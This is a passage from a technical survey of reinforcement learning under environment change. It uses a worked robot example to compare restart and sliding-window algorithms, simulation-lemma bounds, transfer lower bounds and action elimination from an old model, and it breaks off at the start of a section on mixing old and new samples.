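A window that spans a change also mixes samples from two environments, and the resulting model may not resemble either. Mao and colleagues point to an example by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu in which the estimated model wrongly gives the agent a very low chance of getting from one state to another. An agent that plans with this model may never try to make that move, so it may never collect the samples that would correct the error.

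### Restarts

The alternative is to restart learning from scratch at intervals. Each restart discards recent samples along with old ones, but the agent never mixes data from before and after a restart, and between restarts it can run an ordinary algorithm for fixed environments.

In *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner, Gajane and Auer use a known variation budget to decide when to restart. Under gradual drift, every step is a change, so a bound based on the number of changes is useless. Their algorithm is similar to SW-UCRL, but it widens the range of plausible MDPs by the amount the environment may have changed. Without restarts, the regret bound contains a term of 2T(Vʳ + DVᵖ), where Vʳ and Vᵖ are the total changes in rewards and transition probabilities. For the robot with D = 10, a total change of 0.05 in the transition probabilities makes this term as large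 as T, which is the most the robot could lose.

With restarts, the regret is of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A, where B = Vʳ + Vᵖ is the budget for change in the environment. The i-th phase between restarts lasts i²/B² steps, so if B = 0.1, the first three phases last 100, 400 and 900 steps. The phases can get longer because a fixed budget spread over a longer run means less change per step.

RestartQ-UCB, the algorithm of Mao and colleagues, comes closer to the lower bound. It is model-free, meaning it keeps a table of action values instead of estimating transition probabilities. At each restart, it sets every value to the highest possible total reward, then lowers the values as it collects data. The agent therefore keeps trying an action until the data show that it is worse than another.

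The first version of the algorithm also adds a bonus for drift, which requires knowing how much the environment changes between one restart and the next. Mao and colleagues found that they could leave this bonus out, because it raises every estimate by the same amount and so does not change which action looks best. The agent then needs to know only the total budget B. For long enough runs, the number of restarts is of order B^(2/3) T^(1/3)/(SA)^(1/3). With B = 1 and a run of a billion steps, the robot would restart about 100 times, or once every 10 million steps. A budget eight times as large would require four times as many restarts.

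The table compares these methods for the robot, with D and H both equal to 10. The last column gives the factor that multiplies T^(2/3) and the cube root of the amount of change, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Agent must know | Order of regret | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window (Gajane and colleagues) | Number of jumps, l | l^(1/3) T^(2/3) D^(2/3) S^(2/3) A^(1/3) | 215 |
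| Restarts with a model (Ortner and colleagues) | Variation in each phase | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S A^(1/2) | 3,160 |
| Restarts without a model (Mao and colleagues) | Total variation, B | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) H (SA)^(1/3) | 100 |
| Lower bound (Mao and colleagues) | – | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) H^(2/3) (SA)^(1/3) | 46 |

The rows use slightly different settings and measures of change, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The two model-based methods depend more heavily on S because they estimate the whole distribution of the next state, as the naive analysis of the fixed case does. RestartQ-UCB's bound is only a factor of H^(1/3) above the lower bound, which Mao and colleagues suspect is too low.

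All of these methods need some advance knowledge of how much or how often the environment changes, and learning that from data is a separate problem.

Mao and colleagues also tested restarts on a small task that is hard to explore. The agent chooses one of two paths and must pick the correct action at every step to reach its end. A wrong action sends it to a dead end that gives a small, steady reward. The reward is 1 at the end of one path and 0.25 at the end of the other, and the two swap every 1,000 episodes. Over 5,000 episodes, RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a method that restarted but explored only by choosing a random action 5% of the time. The agent restarted every 1,000 episodes, in step with the swaps, although Mao and colleagues report that other intervals gave very similar results.

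### Small, moderate and large drift

Discarding old data is not always worthwhile. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Nonstationary Low-Rank MDPs* (Cheng, Yang and Liang, 2023) shows how the best window depends on the amount of drift. In a low-rank MDP, each transition probability is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one for the state-action pair and one for the next state. The learner knows neither list. The number of states can be infinite because the bounds depend on d instead.

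Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, PORTAL, runs for K rounds, and the environment can change between rounds. PORTAL estimates the model from the last W rounds and resets its policy every τ rounds. They bound how far, on average, its policies fall short of the best policy for each round, and the bound differs across three regimes.

- When the environment hardly drifts, the best choice is W = τ = K, so PORTAL never forgets anything. The average shortfall falls as 1/√K, as it would in a fixed environment.

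- Under moderate drift, a shorter window is better. The bound then has one term that falls as (Δ₁/K)^(1/6) and another that falls as (Δ₂/K)^(1/3), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are two different variation budgets.

- When the budgets grow in proportion to K, neither term shrinks, and more rounds bring no guaranteed improvement.

With a fixed budget, halving the sixth-root term takes 64 times as many rounds, whereas halving a cube-root term would take eight times as many. Cheng and colleagues prove only upper bounds, so the slower rate may reflect their analysis more than a real difficulty of low-rank environments.

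How change is measured also matters. Part of Δ₁ is a sum of the square roots of the changes in transition probabilities. A single jump of 1 adds 1 to this sum, but 10,000 changes of 0.0001 add a total of 100. The bound is therefore much worse for steady drift than for one large jump, even though an ordinary variation budget would be 1 in both cases.

Δ₂ includes changes in the optimal policy, which can be large even if the environment barely changes. If two actions are nearly tied, a tiny drift can change which one is better. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* treats such near-ties as a main cause of tracking error. Its method estimates how close the agent is to such a tie and adjusts how intensively the agent learns. In its experiments, the gains were largest in environments that oscillated or often switched the best action.

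*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the 2019 paper, reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of environments. Its sliding-window method is provably efficient unless the variation budget is very large, and it outperforms earlier optimistic algorithms when the budget is small.

### Forgetting only as much as necessary

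A full restart discards what the agent has learned, even if most of it is still roughly right. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proposes a partial restart, which raises each learned value only by the most that the optimal value can have changed. If rewards are fixed, the transition probabilities have changed by at most 0.1 in total and future rewards add up to at most 10, the optimal value can have changed by at most ½ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. The robot would then raise a learned value of 3 to 3.5, whereas RestartQ-UCB would reset it to 10. With the partial restart, the robot has far fewer overestimates to correct before it acts well again. The method depends on the paper's assumption that the learned value has not fallen below the lowest true optimal value since the last restart.

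The paper combines this idea with rules that trigger restarts based on the observed rewards, or that reset only some of the values. These changes reduced dynamic regret by up to 91% on the two-path task and 74% on randomly generated environments, compared with RestartQ-UCB.

These gains are consistent with the lower bound. In the hard environment, each switch makes everything the agent has learned about the good action useless. In Mao and colleagues' version of the two-path task, a swap changes only the rewards at the two ends, and the correct action at every step along the way stays the same.

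## When does an old model make new samples unnecessary, and when does it save none?

An agent in a drifting environment never finishes learning, but if the environment changes once and then stays fixed, the agent can finish, and it can start from its model of the old environment. Suppose the robot's old model has every transition probability from before the change exactly right. All it knows about the new building is that no state-action pair's transition probabilities have changed by more than β, which in this section is a total variation distance. If β is small enough, the robot needs no new samples, but if β is only a few times larger, the old model saves none in some buildings.

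### Changes too small to matter

If the total variation distance is β, we can imagine the two buildings running side by side, with the same action having the same result in both except with probability β. For β = 0.0025, the results differ on average at most once in 400 steps. Over a horizon of ten steps, the chance of any difference is about 2.5%. A difference changes the total reward by at most 10 points, so the value of a policy should change by no more than about 0.25.

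The simulation lemma, a standard result from around 2000, makes this precise. Take any policy, and let V be its value in the old building and V′ its value in the new one. The rewards are the same in both. If P and P′ stand for averaging over the next location with the old and new probabilities, the Bellman equations for the two values give

V′ − V = γ(P′ − P)V + γP′(V′ − V)

Let D be the largest difference between V and V′ in any state. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so changing the probabilities by β changes the average of V by at most β/(1−γ). The other term is at most γD. So D ≤ γβ/(1−γ) + γD, which gives

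D ≤ γβ/(1−γ)²

For the robot, this is 90β.

If the robot keeps using its old best policy after the change, it falls short of the new best policy by at most 2D. The old policy may have lost up to D and the other may have gained up to D, but the old policy was at least as good before the change. Leaving out the factor γ, the loss is at most 2β/(1−γ)², or 200β for the robot. With an allowed error of 0.5, the robot can therefore keep its old policy without taking any samples if β is at most 0.0025.

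The factor of two is needed because one action can get worse while another gets better. Suppose that at one location the robot has two ways to earn 1 point per step, and each gets it stuck for good with probability 0.0025. Both are worth 9.78, and the robot uses the first. After the change, the first has a risk of 0.005 and the second has none. They are now worth 9.57 and 10, so the robot loses 0.43 by still using the first, although neither risk changed by more than 0.0025.

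For larger changes, the simple bound is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its proof in effect lets the two environments diverge by another β at every step, until they differ by more than 100%. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. After t steps, the overlap is still at least (1−β)ᵗ, and the value of a policy therefore changes by at most

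1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−β))

No smaller bound is possible. A state where the agent earns 1 forever in one environment, and drops out with probability β per step in the other, has exactly this difference in value. Doubling the bound limits the loss from keeping the old policy:

| Largest change, β | Loss by the simple bound | Loss by Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
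| 0.05 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 9.5 |

No policy can lose more than 10 points, so even the better bound guarantees almost nothing at β = 0.1. Waxing the loading bay floor changed one action by 0.3.

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states the lemma with a maximum loss of 2H²β for tasks in episodes of H steps. A slightly more careful sum halves this. A different result at step h can only affect the H − h rewards still to come, and the number of affected rewards, summed over all steps, is H(H−1)/2. Doubling that for the two policies gives a loss below H²β. A change of at most ε/H² is therefore harmless. For episodes of ten steps and ε = 0.5, this limit is 0.005.

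These limits are strict because they assume that a different result can make the robot lose all its reward. If the optimal values of any two locations differ by at most 2 points, both before and after the change, the 10 in the calculation becomes a 2, and the discounted robot can tolerate a β of 0.0125.

The robot also has to know that β is this small. Detecting a shift of 0.0025 in a 50–50 outcome takes about 0.25/0.0025² = 40,000 tries. For 1,000 pairs that is 40 million samples, ten times the 4 million needed to learn the building from scratch. The lemma is therefore useful when the limit on the change comes from something other than sampling, such as the known accuracy of a simulator. A few hundred runs of the old policy can show whether it still gets as much reward as before, but not whether the new building offers something better.

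### Changes just large enough to erase the benefit

It would be natural to expect the savings to shrink gradually as β grows. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case they don't. In their setting, the agent has data from an old environment and knows that no pair has changed by more than α in total variation. If α is at least 48ε/H², then for every algorithm there is a pair of old and new environments where finding an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of

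H³SA/ε²

new samples. This is the same order as for an agent with no old data.

Their construction, adapted to the robot, has 98 rooms, a workshop and a cupboard. Each episode lasts ten steps and starts in a random room. Whichever action the robot takes in a room, it stays there with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1. In the old building, a robot that leaves is equally likely to enter the workshop, where it earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or the cupboard, where it earns nothing. All ten actions in every room of the old building are therefore equally good.

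In the new building, one action in each room is slightly better. If the robot leaves while using it, the chance of reaching the workshop is ½ + x instead of ½. There are 10⁹⁸ ways to choose the better actions. Each gives a different possible new building, and all these buildings are equally far from the old one. The old data have the same distribution whichever new building the robot is in, so even unlimited old data provide no information about which actions are now better.

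The powers of H follow from how rarely the robot leaves a room.

- An agent that misses the better actions loses roughly xH/3 per episode, because it typically has a sizable share of the H steps left when it leaves. To cost the agent ε, x only has to be on the order of ε/H.
- The robot leaves with probability 1/H per step, so the transition probabilities of the better action differ from the old ones by only x/H. That is on the order of ε/H².
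- Telling ½ from ½ + x takes on the order of 1/x² departures, and each takes about H tries. That makes H/x², or H³/ε², tries for every pair.

Qu and colleagues choose x = 48ε/H to make the proof work, and the theorem only covers errors up to 1/48. With ε = 0.02 and ten-step episodes, the simulation lemma shows that a change of 0.0002 is harmless, while the lower bound applies at a change of 0.0096. The proof shows that about 33,000 new samples are necessary, far fewer than the 2.5 billion given by the formula without constants.

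The two thresholds, ε/H² and 48ε/H², differ only by a factor of 48, and much of that factor is probably slack in the proof. We can check this by calculating the loss directly for the robot's usual error of 0.5. With x = 0.2, each better action differs from its old version by 0.02. A robot that never uses the better actions loses 0.70 per episode, and it must find them in at least 28 of the 98 rooms to bring the loss below 0.5. So a change of 0.005 requires no new samples, but after a change four times as large, the robot may have to test the actions room by room, as it would without the old model.

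An old model with a given β provides a certain accuracy without new samples but, in the worst case, doesn't reduce the number needed for greater accuracy. If β = 0.001 and H = 10, the robot starts with a policy that is within 0.1 of the best. To guarantee an error of 0.002 in every possible new building, it needs as many samples, up to a constant factor, as a robot without the old model. Wu and colleagues give a lower bound on the error that covers both cases. With unlimited old data, the bound is on the order of H²β or the error that the agent would reach from new data alone, whichever is smaller.

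Old models can still be useful despite this result. A minimax lower bound requires only one bad case, and Qu and colleagues call theirs conservative. In their case, every choice in the old environment is tied, and the change breaks each tie by barely enough to matter. In a real building, driving into a wall is usually much worse than driving down the corridor, and a small change won't reverse that. The agent may also know more about the change than its maximum size. HySRL, an algorithm from the same paper, saves samples when the shift is separable, meaning that no state-action pair has changed by only a tiny amount.

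### A model that is wrong at a single pair

In the example above, something changes in every room. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows that even a single large error can be enough to make an old model useless.

In one example, an agent is looking for the only gate in a long wall, with a reward behind it. An episode ends whenever the agent runs into the wall. The old model has no gate, so it is wrong at exactly one state-action pair, but it contains no information about where the gate is. With 100 possible places, the agent has to try about 50 on average.

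The formal proof uses a noisy version. Each of A actions leads to a different room, and every room gives a reward with probability ½, except one where the probability is ½ + ε. In the model, the probability is ½ in every room. Finding the special room takes on the order of A/ε² tries. If the agent makes several choices in a row before it reaches a room, the number of rooms multiplies. Three choices among ten actions lead to 1,000 rooms, and finding the special one then takes about 400,000 tries if ε = 0.05.

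The gate also shows why testing the old policy isn't enough. An error at one state-action pair affects a policy's value more when the policy visits that pair more often, and Jiang proves a version of the simulation lemma that weights errors this way. The old best policy never goes near the gate, so its value is the same in both environments. The entire loss comes from missing a different policy that uses the gate and is worthless under the old model.

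Jiang's remedy is to require the old model to be "always optimistic", meaning that its best value must stay at least as high as the true one no matter which of its errors the agent has already corrected. It is not enough for the value to be that high before any corrections. Suppose the model has a gate in the wrong place. The agent goes there, hits the wall and corrects the model, which then has no gate at all. The agent could have produced the original model itself by guessing a location for the gate.

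Under this condition, the agent can learn by repairing the model:

1. It computes the best policy for the current model and tries it in the real environment.
2. If the policy earns about as much as the model predicts, the agent keeps it. The prediction was optimistic, so the policy must be nearly optimal.
3. Otherwise, the agent keeps running the policy until it has enough samples of some pair, replaces that pair's probabilities in the model with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

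This works because a disappointing policy must be visiting pairs that are wrong and not yet repaired. By the weighted lemma, it makes at least ε/10 such visits per episode on average, where ε is a fraction of the largest possible total reward. With k wrong pairs, the agent needs on the order of k²H⁴/ε³ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states and actions.

The robot's allowed error is 5% of the maximum reward, so repairing a model with 20 wrong pairs would take about 32 billion episodes, compared with 400,000 for learning the whole building from scratch. If both formulas hold exactly, repair takes fewer episodes only when the building has more than about 80 million pairs. Jiang suspects that the dependence on both ε and k can be improved.

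He also gives an algorithm for simulators that the agent can't edit. It treats an episode in the simulator as over whenever the agent reaches a pair that it has found to be wrong. This reduces H⁴ to H², but the agent can no longer plan routes through those pairs, even if good ones exist in the real environment.

Both algorithms alternate between planning in the model and collecting real data. Jiang proves that if the agent collects all its data before it uses the model, no algorithm can keep the number of samples independent of the size of the environment, even when the model meets his condition.

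### Using an old model to explore

A model that is too inaccurate to provide a good policy may still show the agent where to collect data. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that exploring usually takes less precision than solving the task. A robot arm needs exact movements to push a puck to a target, but rough ones are enough to hit the puck and see how it slides.

Their algorithm first uses a simulator to learn a set of policies that together reach many situations. The agent follows these policies in the real environment, switches to random actions partway through each episode, and estimates action values from the results. Finally, it tests the learned policy against the simulator's best policy and keeps whichever earns more reward.

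They prove that, in one example, this takes a number of episodes polynomial in the horizon H, while using the simulator's best policy with some random actions takes about 2ᴴ. But they compare it with simple exploration methods, not with the best possible algorithm. Their general bound grows as H¹⁶/ε⁸, so it doesn't improve on the N/ε² rate.

The theorem also requires a very accurate simulator. With ten actions and ten-step episodes, the transition probabilities can be off by at most about two in a million. By the simulation lemma, the best policy in such a simulator is already within about 0.0003 of optimal in the real environment, so the guarantee adds something only if the target error is smaller than that.

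The experiment with a real robot arm is better evidence that the idea is useful. The method succeeded in all six trials of the puck task, while standard transfer from the simulator always failed.

### How far the optimal values can move

In the hard examples of Qu and colleagues and the noisy version of Jiang's, many actions have exactly equal values in the old model, so a tiny change can decide which one is best. An action that is far enough ahead of the others stays the best after the change, and the lead it needs depends on how much the optimal action values, Q*, can move.

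*Tracking Drift* bounds how far Q* has moved by inserting the old Q* into the right-hand side of the new Bellman equation. If m is the largest difference between the result and the old Q* at any state-action pair, the new Q* is within m/(1−γ) of the old one. As in the simulation lemma, this follows because the distance D between them satisfies D ≤ m + γD. If the robot's transition probabilities have changed by up to 0.0025, m is at most 0.9 × 0.0025 × 10 = 0.0225, and Q* has moved by at most 0.225. Because m depends on the old values, it is much smaller if the change only shifts probability between locations that are about equally good.

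*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) gives bounds that cover every part of the environment that can change.

- For transition probabilities, an earlier bound multiplied the largest change in any single probability by the number of states. Csáji and Monostori replace this product with the ℓ1 distance. Suppose an action's probability of reaching one location falls by 0.01 and its probability of reaching another rises by 0.01. For the robot's 100 locations, the earlier bound lets the optimal values move by 90, and the new one by 1.8. (That is twice the simulation lemma's 0.9 because they allow negative rewards, which doubles the range of values.)
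- If no reward changes by more than 0.05, the robot's optimal values move by at most 0.05/(1−γ) = 0.5. A change in rewards therefore costs one factor of the horizon, and a change in transitions costs two.
- A change in the discount factor can have an unlimited effect. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 can move the values by 10, and going from 0.99 to 0.995, a step only a tenth as large, can move them by 100.

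Tasks without a discount factor have a similar bound. Chen and Luo (2022), in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, study an agent that has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. If T is the number of steps the best policy needs on average from the start, and C is its highest expected cost from any state, the optimal cost from the start can move by at most

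(change in costs + C × change in transitions) × T

The change in transitions is an ℓ1 distance. Suppose each step counts as 1 and the robot needs 20 steps, so T and C are both 20. A change of 0.001 in the transitions then lengthens its best route by at most 0.4 steps. A robot with a short task can therefore tolerate much larger changes than one with a long task.

How hard a change is to learn depends on more than how far the values move. In Chen and Luo's lower bound on dynamic regret, changes in transitions count C² times as much as changes in costs, even though the optimal values are only C times as sensitive to transitions as to costs. This is because it takes a smaller change in transitions than in costs to make one option slightly better and equally hard to find.

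*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* applies this kind of analysis to an environment that changes smoothly. It shows that Q* changes no faster than the rate of change of the rewards times 1/(1−γ), plus the rate of change of the transitions times a constant over (1−γ)². The rate for transitions depends on how far apart the affected states are. Suppose neighbouring locations differ in value by at most 0.1, and waxing a floor shifts 0.3 of the probability from one location to its neighbour. The expected value of the next location then changes by at most 0.03. A bound based on total variation would allow a change of up to 3, because total variation is the same whether the probability shifts to a neighbour or to the far end of the building.

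The paper's bound on the total movement of Q* also has terms for changes in the speed of the drift and for near-ties between actions. These terms aren't needed here, because the argument from *Tracking Drift* applies to any two environments, regardless of how one drifted into the other.

More usefully for an agent with an old model, the paper proves that the optimal policy stays exactly the same under small enough changes if the best action has a clear lead in every state. For the robot, Q* moves by at most 90 times the change in total variation. If the best action leads by at least 1 point in every state, a change of 0.0055 can change each action's value by less than 0.5, so the best action stays ahead. The old policy then loses nothing, whereas the simulation lemma alone would allow it to lose almost a full point. If the lead is smaller in a few states, only the actions close to the best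 one in those states are in doubt.

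## How does ruling out actions reduce the number of samples?

An old model may be too inaccurate to identify the best action in the new environment but still accurate enough to rule out bad ones. Suppose that at one spot in the old building, driving down the corridor was worth 8 and driving down the stairs was worth 2. If no value can have changed by more than 1, the corridor is still worth at least 7 and the stairs at most 3, so the robot can rule out the stairs without trying them.

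Feng and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. They assume that the agent knows the old model exactly, can sample any state-action pair in the new environment through a generative model, and knows a limit β on the change. In this section, β is an ℓ1 distance and also limits how much any reward can change.

### Discarding actions without sampling them

The reasoning behind the simulation lemma, applied to changes in both rewards and transition probabilities, shows that Q* moves by at most

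β/(1−γ)²

When β = 0.01, the value of each of the robot's actions can change by at most β/(1−γ)², which is 1 point. In the worst case, the action that was best in the old model loses 1 point and another gains 1 point. An action can therefore be best in the new environment only if its value in the old model was within 2β/(1−γ)², or 2 points, of the best action's value.

The algorithm has three steps:

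1. It solves the old model to get the value of every action.
2. In each state, it keeps the actions within the threshold and discards the rest.
3. It runs a standard learner in the new environment, using only the actions that remain.

If N_surv is the number of surviving actions, added up over all states where the agent has a choice, the number of samples is on the order of

N_surv/((1−γ)³ε²)

If 2 of the 10 actions survive at each of the 100 locations, N_surv is 200, and the number of samples needed falls from 4 million to 800,000. *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), which combines action elimination with deep reinforcement learning, likewise estimates that learning speeds up roughly in proportion to the share of actions removed. It adds that the agent then needs accurate value estimates only for the remaining actions.

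Feng and colleagues write N for this count, so the bound in their abstract looks the same as the usual N/ε² bound, but it can be far lower.

Their exact threshold is slightly smaller than 2β/(1−γ)²:

min{2/(1−γ), 2β/(1−γ)²} − ε(1−γ)/2

For the robot, this threshold is 1.975. The last term lets the agent discard an action that might be the best by a margin of up to 0.025. Losing that much at every step adds up to 0.25 over the horizon, which leaves only 0.25 of the allowed error of 0.5 for learning. Halving the error available for learning quadruples the number of samples, from 800,000 to 3.2 million, so a threshold of exactly 2 is better for the robot. With that threshold, it never discards the best action and can use the whole 0.5 for learning. The theorem ignores constant factors, so its result is the same for both thresholds.

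The count also leaves out states with a single action, on the grounds that there is nothing to explore there. I think this makes the count too low, because a standard learner samples those states too, since what happens there affects the value of choices elsewhere. In the environments that Feng and colleagues use for their own lower bound, all the randomness is in states with a single action.

### How large a threshold the robot needs

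The robot rarely loses 2 points from an ordinary mistake. If it drives one step the wrong way and can drive straight back, it loses two steps, which is at most 10 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9 points. With a threshold of 2, it would have to keep every such action and could discard only actions with lasting consequences, such as driving down the stairs.

The robot can use a smaller threshold if the rewards stay the same. An ℓ1 change of 0.01 is a total variation distance of 0.005, so Q* moves by at most 90 × 0.005 = 0.45. That lowers the threshold to 0.9.

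The robot also has the old values, so it can use the argument from *Tracking Drift*, in which how far Q* moves depends on how much the old values differ between locations. If they span 2 points instead of 10, the threshold falls to 0.18. In a building where mistakes are easy to undo, the action gaps are small, but the values also span a smaller range, so the method can still work.

### From no samples to no saving

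In the best case, only one action remains in each state, so the old policy is still optimal and the robot needs no new samples. With β = 0.01 and the original threshold, this happens if the best action leads by at least 2 points at every location.

In the worst case, all the actions in each state have the same value in the old model. None of them can be ruled out, however small β is, so the robot needs as many samples as it would without the old model. Qu and colleagues used the same kind of tie in their lower bound.

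Between these extremes, Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound, but with a smaller threshold. Their old environment resembles the hard environments for the fixed case, with each action leading to its own self-looping state. The change lowers the value of the action that was best and raises the values of some others, until all the actions within the smaller threshold are nearly equal. One of these actions is better than the rest by a margin on the order of ε, and it could be any of them. All these possible new environments are within β of the old one, so the agent has to test each of these actions.

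When ε is very small, the smaller threshold is about

γβV²/(1+γβV)

where V is the value of the best action in the old model. With V = 8 and β = 0.01, this is 0.54. In these environments, the agent has to sample actions that trailed by less than 0.54 and can discard those that trailed by more than 2. The theorems leave open what it must do with the actions in between. If there are none, the two bounds count the same actions and match up to logarithmic factors. This happens when the old model has a few good actions that are far ahead of the rest.

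The lower bound doesn't cover the robot's task. It requires β greater than (1−γ)/10, which is exactly 0.01 here, and an allowed error of roughly 0.001 or less. 800,000 samples are enough, up to constants and logarithms, but nobody has proved that the robot needs that many.

Feng and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that updates a table of action values, on a sailing task. They ran it with and without starting values from an old model that was off by up to β = 0.3. The version with the old values did better at first, but both versions needed the same number of samples to reach high rewards. This is only weak evidence about ruling out actions, because neither version discarded any. At this β, the threshold can't exclude any action unless the horizon is shorter than two steps.

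### When the gap matters more than ε

Ruling out actions reduces N, and the number of samples needed per action can also fall. The factor of 1/ε² comes from environments where the best action's value exceeds the next best by only about ε. Suppose instead that in the new building, this gap is more than g = 1 at every location. Once the robot has estimated every action value to within 0.5, the best action also has the highest estimate, so the robot's policy is exactly optimal.

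Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021), in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an accuracy of just under g/2 is always enough, and in the worst case necessary. The robot reaches it after about 4 million samples. For an allowed error of 0.05, the usual formula gives 400 million, but the robot has already found the best policy after 1% of that. The cost is then on the order of

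N/((1−γ)³g²)

which no longer depends on ε. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, prove an upper bound of this order for a learner with a generative model, in the limit where the allowed chance of failure, δ, is very small.

Taupin, Jedra and Proutière (2022), in *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs*, give a formula that covers both large and small ε. For environments described by d features, the number of samples grows as d(log(1/δ) + d)/(ε+g)². With g = 1, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.05 roughly doubles this number, whereas 1/ε² grows a hundredfold.

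Each action also has its own gap. Ruling out an action by sampling takes on the order of 1/gap² samples, so an action that trails by 4 points takes about a sixteenth as many as one that trails by 1. An earlier algorithm called BESPOKE makes use of this. According to Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, its cost, apart from the horizon, is the sum over all pairs of

1/max(ε², gap²)

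This makes the old model less valuable than the fivefold saving suggests. That saving is relative to a learner that samples every action equally often. Suppose that at each location in the new building, two actions are within 0.5 points of each other and the other eight trail by 3 points. By this formula, the two good actions need 4 units of samples each and the eight bad ones need 1/9 each, for a total of 8.9. Discarding the bad ones in advance reduces the total to 8, a saving of 10%. The actions that an old model can safely exclude tend to be the ones that take the fewest samples to exclude.

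In practice, adapting to the gaps itself takes many samples. BESPOKE starts by sampling every pair a fixed number of times, which would be about 19 billion times per pair for the robot with δ = 0.05. This phase made up more than 99% of BESPOKE's samples in Al Marjani and Proutiere's experiments on two small random environments. If an old model rules out actions from the start, the robot never has to sample them, which is also safer when an action is dangerous, such as driving down the stairs.

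### Finding the best action without knowing the gap

BESPOKE has another weakness. The best action in each state has a gap of zero, so the formula uses the full 1/ε² for it. With ε = 0.05, the robot's 100 best actions alone would account for 40 million samples, although 4 million are enough to find them. Wagenmaker and colleagues avoid this by giving the best action the gap of the second-best action, if there is no tie.

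The robot doesn't know the gaps in advance, so it also needs a way to tell when it has enough samples. Al Marjani and Proutiere's algorithm, KLB-TS, stops once it can rule out, with high confidence, every environment in which a policy other than the one it has chosen would be best. In their experiments, it needed far fewer samples than BESPOKE, but it used more than its theoretical bound until δ, the allowed probability of error, was as small as 10⁻¹⁴.

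Such a rule fails when actions are tied. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) compares two environments of the same size. In one, nothing is random and a single path earns far more than any other, so a few episodes should be enough. In the other, every action gives the same reward, but the agent doesn't know this and has to estimate all policies to within ε. If the agent must find the exact optimum, it may never be able to stop, because no amount of data can rule out a tiny difference between tied actions.

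They also show that an existing algorithm, PEDEL, comes close to the smallest possible number of episodes when δ is small. But PEDEL has to list every deterministic policy, and there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them with 100 locations, 10 actions and episodes of ten steps.

The algorithm in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) does not need the list. It computes the best policy for its current estimates, then draws random environments that are plausible given the data until it finds one where that policy is not optimal. It uses this environment to decide where to explore next. For the robot, this takes on the order of a million operations per episode. The number of episodes is optimal in the limit of very small δ, if the best policy is unique and the goal is to find exactly that policy.

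### Reaching the places that need samples

Without a generative model, the robot has to travel to the locations where it wants to test actions. A large gap then helps less, because some locations may be hard to reach. If the robot visits a location in 5% of its episodes and loses 1 point there each time, its average loss is 0.05 points per episode. To lose less, it has to learn the right action there, but it may need about 20 episodes for each sample.

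This explains why Wu and colleagues find that the number of episodes grows as 1/(εg) when the agent only has to be within ε of optimal on average over its starting states. In the worst case, halving ε doubles the number of episodes, however large the gap g is. In any one building, the number eventually stops growing as ε shrinks, because even the rarest location has a fixed chance of being visited.

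A bad action can be the fastest way to such a location. In *Beyond No Regret*, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe an environment where the best first action leads to a certain state with a small probability p, while a bad action always leads there. An algorithm that aims for low regret mostly takes the good action, so it needs about 1/p times as many episodes to learn what to do in that state, or 100 times as many if p = 0.01. A robot that has ruled out an action for its final policy should therefore still be able to explore with it.

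### Why the threshold can fail

The method of Feng and colleagues depends on the value assumed for β. If the robot assumes β = 0.01 but the true value is 0.02, an action that trailed by 3 points in the old model may now lead by 1. The robot has already discarded that action, so it will never sample it or discover the mistake.

Wu and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge of the change is necessary. Earlier work studied problems with a single state and one-step episodes. It showed that, without such knowledge, no method that uses old data from a shifted environment can guarantee a better result than learning from new data alone. These problems are a special case of MDPs, so the same limit applies to MDPs in general.

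Errors in the old model also raise the threshold. If each old action value may be off by 0.5, the gap between two actions may be off by 1, so the threshold rises from 2 to 3.

The horizon is the tightest restriction. The threshold grows with 1/(1−γ)², but the highest possible value only with 1/(1−γ), so Feng and colleagues' method can exclude an action only if β is below (1−γ)/2.

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | 2β/(1−γ)² at β = 0.01 | β must be below |
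|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 is enough to prevent the robot from ruling out any actions. Waxing a single floor can also prevent this, because the change of 0.6 at the loading bay raises β to 0.6 for the whole building.

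## How much is an old sample worth when the size of the change is known?

A single bound, β, applied to the whole building, so one waxed floor was enough to stop the robot from ruling out actions. Wu and colleagues use a separate ℓ1 bound, ν(s,a), for each state-action pair, and they drop the assumption that the agent knows the old model exactly. The robot has only a log of past episodes, so it knows some pairs well and others hardly at all. In this section it works in episodes of ten steps, and it knows the rewards, which have not changed.

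### Mixing old and new samples

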